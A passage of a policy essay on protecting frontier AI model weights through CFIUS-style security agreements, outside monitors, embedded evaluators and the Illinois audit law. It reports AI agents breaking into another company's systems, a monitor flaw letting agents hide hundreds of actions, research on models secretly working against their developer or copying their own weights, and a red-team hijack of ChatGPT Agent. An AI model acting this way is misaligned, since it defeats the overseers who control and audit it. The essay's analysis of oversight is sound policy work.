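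It is hard to tell how many companies follow this advice. In *Security*, a talk that the AI safety organisation FAR.AI posted after the RAND report came out, the speaker said AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, but expected them to move the weights into data centres. The speaker could only estimate which RAND level companies met because none of them stated it publicly.

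Companies describe some of their security measures. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported in 2025 that Anthropic had built an in-house security team and planned to sweep its offices for hidden surveillance devices. But no independent rating of an AI company against RAND's levels appears to be public. Outside reviews published since 2025 have covered narrower subjects, such as a single product or the system a company uses to monitor its AI agents.

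Even if a monitor protected the weights, a rival state could still seek the company's research know-how. RAND has since extended its framework to cover this know-how, which is much harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A monitor able to count the copies of a file could not count the people who remember how a model was trained.

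### Who might take the weights

TikTok's monitor would have watched a company whose owner the government distrusted. An American AI company, by contrast, wants to prevent the theft of its weights, which are among its most valuable property. David Newman's argument that no monitor can make up for a lack of trust therefore applies less strongly here. The company would have little reason to hide a server from a monitor, and could benefit from having someone find its mistakes.

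An AI company's interests still differ from the government's. If thieves used a stolen model to attack a power grid, the company would suffer only part of the harm, so it has less reason to spend money on preventing the theft than the public would like. Security also slows down researchers, which is presumably why weights ended up on laptops. A monitor would mostly look for haste and neglect, as one would have at Marlink or T-Mobile.

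Existing agreements handle insider threats best. An AI company could accept a rule like the one for Google's cable equipment, under which officials would approve each person with access to the servers that hold its weights. The monitor could then compare the approved names with the accounts that can read the weights. This would not stop an approved engineer whom a foreign government had bribed or threatened, but it would leave fewer people worth bribing or threatening.

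AI companies also have to guard against their own AI agents, which are models that can act through software tools, for example by writing and running code on a company's servers. In July 2026 agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The break-in did not involve the theft of OpenAI's own weights, but agents that can break into one company's servers have some of the skills needed to copy files from another's.

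The standard terms of a security agreement deal badly with this threat because they restrict foreign nationals, unapproved employees and the foreign owner, and an AI agent is none of these. An agreement about weights would need to cover every software account as well as every person. The monitor would also have to understand how agents behave, which CFIUS monitors have not needed to do so far.

### Whether a monitor could judge the defences

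Checking whether a company follows its plan takes patience more than rare expertise. A competent security consultant can count the copies of the weights, read the access logs, and check that departing staff promptly lost access. Careless storage is a problem at some companies, so these checks would be useful.

It is much harder for a monitor to judge whether the plan is good enough. An intelligence service may use a software flaw that nobody else knows about, and its activity may look like an engineer's normal work in the logs. A monitor that found no violations for a year would have some evidence of the company's discipline but very little evidence about whether a state had already taken the weights.

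Staged attacks are a better test, and there is some evidence that small expert teams can carry them out. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that specialists at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found two new weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. They first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the weaknesses useless to an attacker, but then combined the weaknesses with a technique for hijacking the agent and produced an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let an intruder control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

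The example concerns a product, not the storage of weights. The same specialists had nearly concluded that the weaknesses did not matter, which shows why a clean result would prove little. An attacker with more people and several years might find weaknesses that a good team missed in a month.

A private monitor could probably assess a company against SL3, since many security firms know how criminals and disloyal employees operate. For SL4 and SL5 it would need help from government agencies that know how foreign intelligence services work, and much of that knowledge is classified. The monitoring agencies could supply cleared specialists, but few are available and the agencies are already short of staff.

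The monitor would also be a target, because an intruder could learn from its reports where the defences were weak. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A company could reduce the risk by making the monitor work on its premises and equipment, though the company would then control the tools the monitor used to check on it.

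### What could give the government a hold

CFIUS cannot act without a foreign investor, and Team Telecom cannot act without an FCC licence. A foreign fund could also try to avoid a CFIUS review by taking only a passive stake. The government would need another source of leverage over a company outside both systems.

Contracts are the easiest to arrange. By May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let US officials test their models, and earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing in updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). These agreements are voluntary, so a company could presumably refuse a monitor without losing much.

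The government has more influence when it is a customer. The Pentagon already sets such conditions for foreign-owned contractors, and it could require AI suppliers of any nationality to accept a monitor for their weights. The requirement would not cover companies willing to give up the sale, though their weights could be just as dangerous in the wrong hands.

Under a bill before the Illinois General Assembly, a developer that wrote a suitable safety protocol and signed a qualifying agreement with a federal agency would count as having met one of the bill's main duties.

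A federal agency that leases land or approves a power connection for a data centre might also attach security conditions, much as the FCC did with the Pacific cable. But those conditions would cover only one site, and the company could keep another copy of the weights in a building that needed no such lease or approval.

A new law would be the most reliable basis for such a monitor. A bipartisan discussion draft from two members of Congress would require large AI developers to hire independent verification organisations licensed and overseen by the federal government (DLA Piper, 2026). Government licensing would be stricter than CFIUS's practice of approving monitors one agreement at a time. Licensing alone would not solve the problem of payment, since developers would still hire the firms that checked them. Virginia has passed a law directing state officials to study a similar system.

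### Chips and the Gulf deals

The closest existing use of security agreements in AI came from chip exports. The United States requires licences to send its most advanced AI chips to some countries, including the United Arab Emirates. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company overseen by the UAE's national security adviser, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. AP's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in AI firm G42* reported that G42 had earlier promised to cut ties with Chinese hardware suppliers, after American officials worried that it was too close to the Chinese government.

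Microsoft (2024) said a binding agreement with assurances to both governments backed the partnership. Despite its title, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement is a contract between the two companies, which consulted the governments while writing it. Microsoft also consulted members of Congress from both parties and changed the draft in response. A later Microsoft post said the agreement commits both companies to meet or exceed American standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and checks on customers' identities.

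It is unclear whether either government can enforce this contract. In practice, the American government's power comes from the licences, because it can refuse Microsoft more chips. Under the Biden administration, Microsoft sent the UAE the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips, a common unit for comparing computing power. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more, under updated security conditions. Smith told Semafor, in *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access*, that meeting the cybersecurity and physical security requirements would help other American companies win licences too.

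These terms probably already protect some American weights. Microsoft uses the chips to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a model cannot run on a chip unless its weights are loaded there. The government also keeps some leverage over companies that want to expand, because they must keep applying for licences. But Microsoft describes only its own "strong compliance infrastructure" and mentions no outside monitor who reports to Washington. The licence conditions also do not apply to a data centre in Virginia, because its chips do not leave the country.

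CFIUS was more directly involved in another G42 investment, in the American chip maker Cerebras. Cerebras announced in March 2025 that the committee had cleared the deal. Any security conditions would be confidential unless the companies revealed them, so other AI companies can copy little from the case.

### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised to run internal controls on its models, have an internal team check the controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and give the resulting reports to an independent committee of its board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating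 ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

The accord differs from a mitigation agreement mainly in who receives the auditor's findings. They go to the company's own directors, and the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* cover what models can do and whether they hack into other systems, but do not mention the theft of weights. The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

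Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. In September it promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

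METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted material. CFIUS allows its monitors much less openness. Other evaluators also have less freedom than METR. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs approval to publish.

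Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admitted that the parallel was imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. A bank examiner works for the regulator and the bank cannot choose a friendlier one, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. A CFIUS monitor is less independent than a bank examiner but more independent than METR.

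METR has some protection from this pressure. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it should depend less on pleasing any one company than a consultancy that relies on monitoring fees. Its small team is a more obvious weakness. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people could not audit a leading AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Krell's firm sells security services, but the size of METR's team supports his claim.

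OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge in September. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of firms but concluded that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

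Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) made the same criticism more harshly. OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo speaks to, and Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which is a reason to read the article's tone with care, but Apollo and Transluce had disclosed many of these limits themselves.

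Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

The four agreements cover alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and the safeguards around models in training and internal use. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether OpenAI would notice. This is relevant to the risk that an agent might copy its own weights, but it won't show whether a foreign spy could copy them. A CFIUS-style monitor with a background in access control would be better placed to check for bribed employees.

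Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions. A government agreement would help most with the last problem, because an AI company can ignore an evaluator's advice but would risk a fine if it ignored CFIUS's monitoring agencies.

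### What Illinois requires

As of July, Illinois had the only American law requiring outside audits of AI developers, according to a DLA Piper briefing. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiation in which the industry had strong influence, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

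The Illinois law makes the largest developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. An independent auditor checks compliance each year, but largely against the company's own plan, so a developer that promises only modest protection could pass. A mitigation agreement is stricter because officials negotiate the terms and can reject weak ones.

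The details are clearest in the version that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, although the final Act may differ on some points. Audits start in 2028 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer may limit the auditor's note-taking and require the review to take place on its premises. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

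The payment rule helps but does not fully fix the monitor's incentives, because a developer can still choose a different auditor the following year. The publication rule is the law's clearest advantage over CFIUS. A company can redact details that would endanger its security, but it must normally describe the kind of information it removed and why.

The law is weaker on theft. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In the Senate's version, unauthorised access to weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights and use them quietly without triggering the duty to report.

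### A hypothetical gap in weight storage

Suppose Congress has given the government the necessary power, and an AI company has signed an agreement that requires an approved security officer and a third-party monitor. The security plan lets 20 people read the weights of an unreleased model. The monitor compares the plan with the storage records and finds a complete copy of the weights on a research server, where 300 accounts can read it, including some that AI agents use. An engineer put it there ten weeks earlier to speed up a test.

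The monitor tells the security officer, who has the copy deleted that afternoon. But the server keeps its logs for only 30 days, so nobody can tell whether anyone copied the file in the 40 days before that.

Under TikTok's 2022 draft agreement, Oracle and the monitor would have reported to both the government and the company. With the same arrangement, the monitoring agencies would probably learn of the gap within days, even if the company preferred to investigate first. If the agreement also had the 48-hour deadline from Google's cable agreement, the company would have until Wednesday to report an incident, but it might argue that a file stored in the wrong place was not an incident. The agreement would therefore need to require reports of serious exposure even if no one could prove a theft.

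The agencies could then ask the FBI whether any foreign intelligence service seemed to have the model, make the company keep its logs for longer, and have the monitor confirm the change. These steps would help, but only if an official read the report promptly. If the agencies decided the lapse was inadvertent and did no harm, they could send a letter without imposing a fine.

The public might never find out. Even T-Mobile's record fine became public only three years after the violations ended. If the AI company received only a letter, outsiders might at most see a sentence on a government website that didn't name the company. Its customers would not know that the model they used might also be running abroad, and rival developers who stored their own weights just as carelessly would not know to fix the problem, even if they could do so quickly.

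The same gap would follow a different route under each of the arrangements that already exist.

| Arrangement | First outsider to learn | What the public could learn |
|---|---|---|
| CFIUS-style agreement (hypothetical) | Monitor, then the monitoring agencies within days | Possibly nothing |
| Illinois law | The yearly auditor, if it finds the gap | A redacted report, within 30 days of the company receiving it |
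| Anthropic and METR | METR, if it looks at weight storage | METR's account, with redactions it can dispute |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Probably nobody, since storage is outside their main subjects | Probably nothing |
| White House accord | An outside auditor, if the company gives it this task | Nothing that the accord guarantees |

A federal agreement would be the fastest way to alert people who could investigate a theft. The Illinois audit could take most of a year to find the weakness, but it would create a public record. Legislators could combine the two by requiring a prompt private report to the government and a short public one once the company had fixed the weakness.

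### Who could use the reports

An outside review can give a company much more detail than it gives the public. In a pilot review at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors the company's agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

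Customers do not need all 61 pages. A hospital or bank choosing an AI supplier would mainly want to know who tested the company, when, against what kind of attacker, and whether the company fixed the problems found. An honest statement that a company met SL3 last year would be useful to them and help an attacker very little. A customer that has paid for a private version of a model has a stronger claim to know, because a thief could copy that version too.

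Strong security costs money and slows research, and a company will be more willing to accept the burden if it knows that its competitors do the same. It cannot learn that from a confidential agreement. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were already unhappy in August 2026 that the government had kept its framework for advanced AI private. Secret agreements with a few large companies would add to that complaint, because outsiders could not tell whether everyone faced the same terms.

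The companies fear that evaluators will pass secrets to competitors. Anthropic has tried to limit this risk by keeping the METR team's work from METR colleagues who cooperate with it on other projects. It withholds the design of its models partly because evaluators may also work for other developers. A monitor responsible only for weight storage would need to know less about how a model works, so this conflict should be easier to manage than it is for METR.

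Other governments have the most to lose from secrecy, since a stolen model could be used against them as easily as against the United States. The CFIUS statute lets the committee share companies' information with allied governments when national security requires it, and a law on weights could allow the same. Allies would still learn only what Washington chose to tell them. A government that distrusted Washington, such as China's, would have little reason to believe even a competent monitor if it reported to American agencies.
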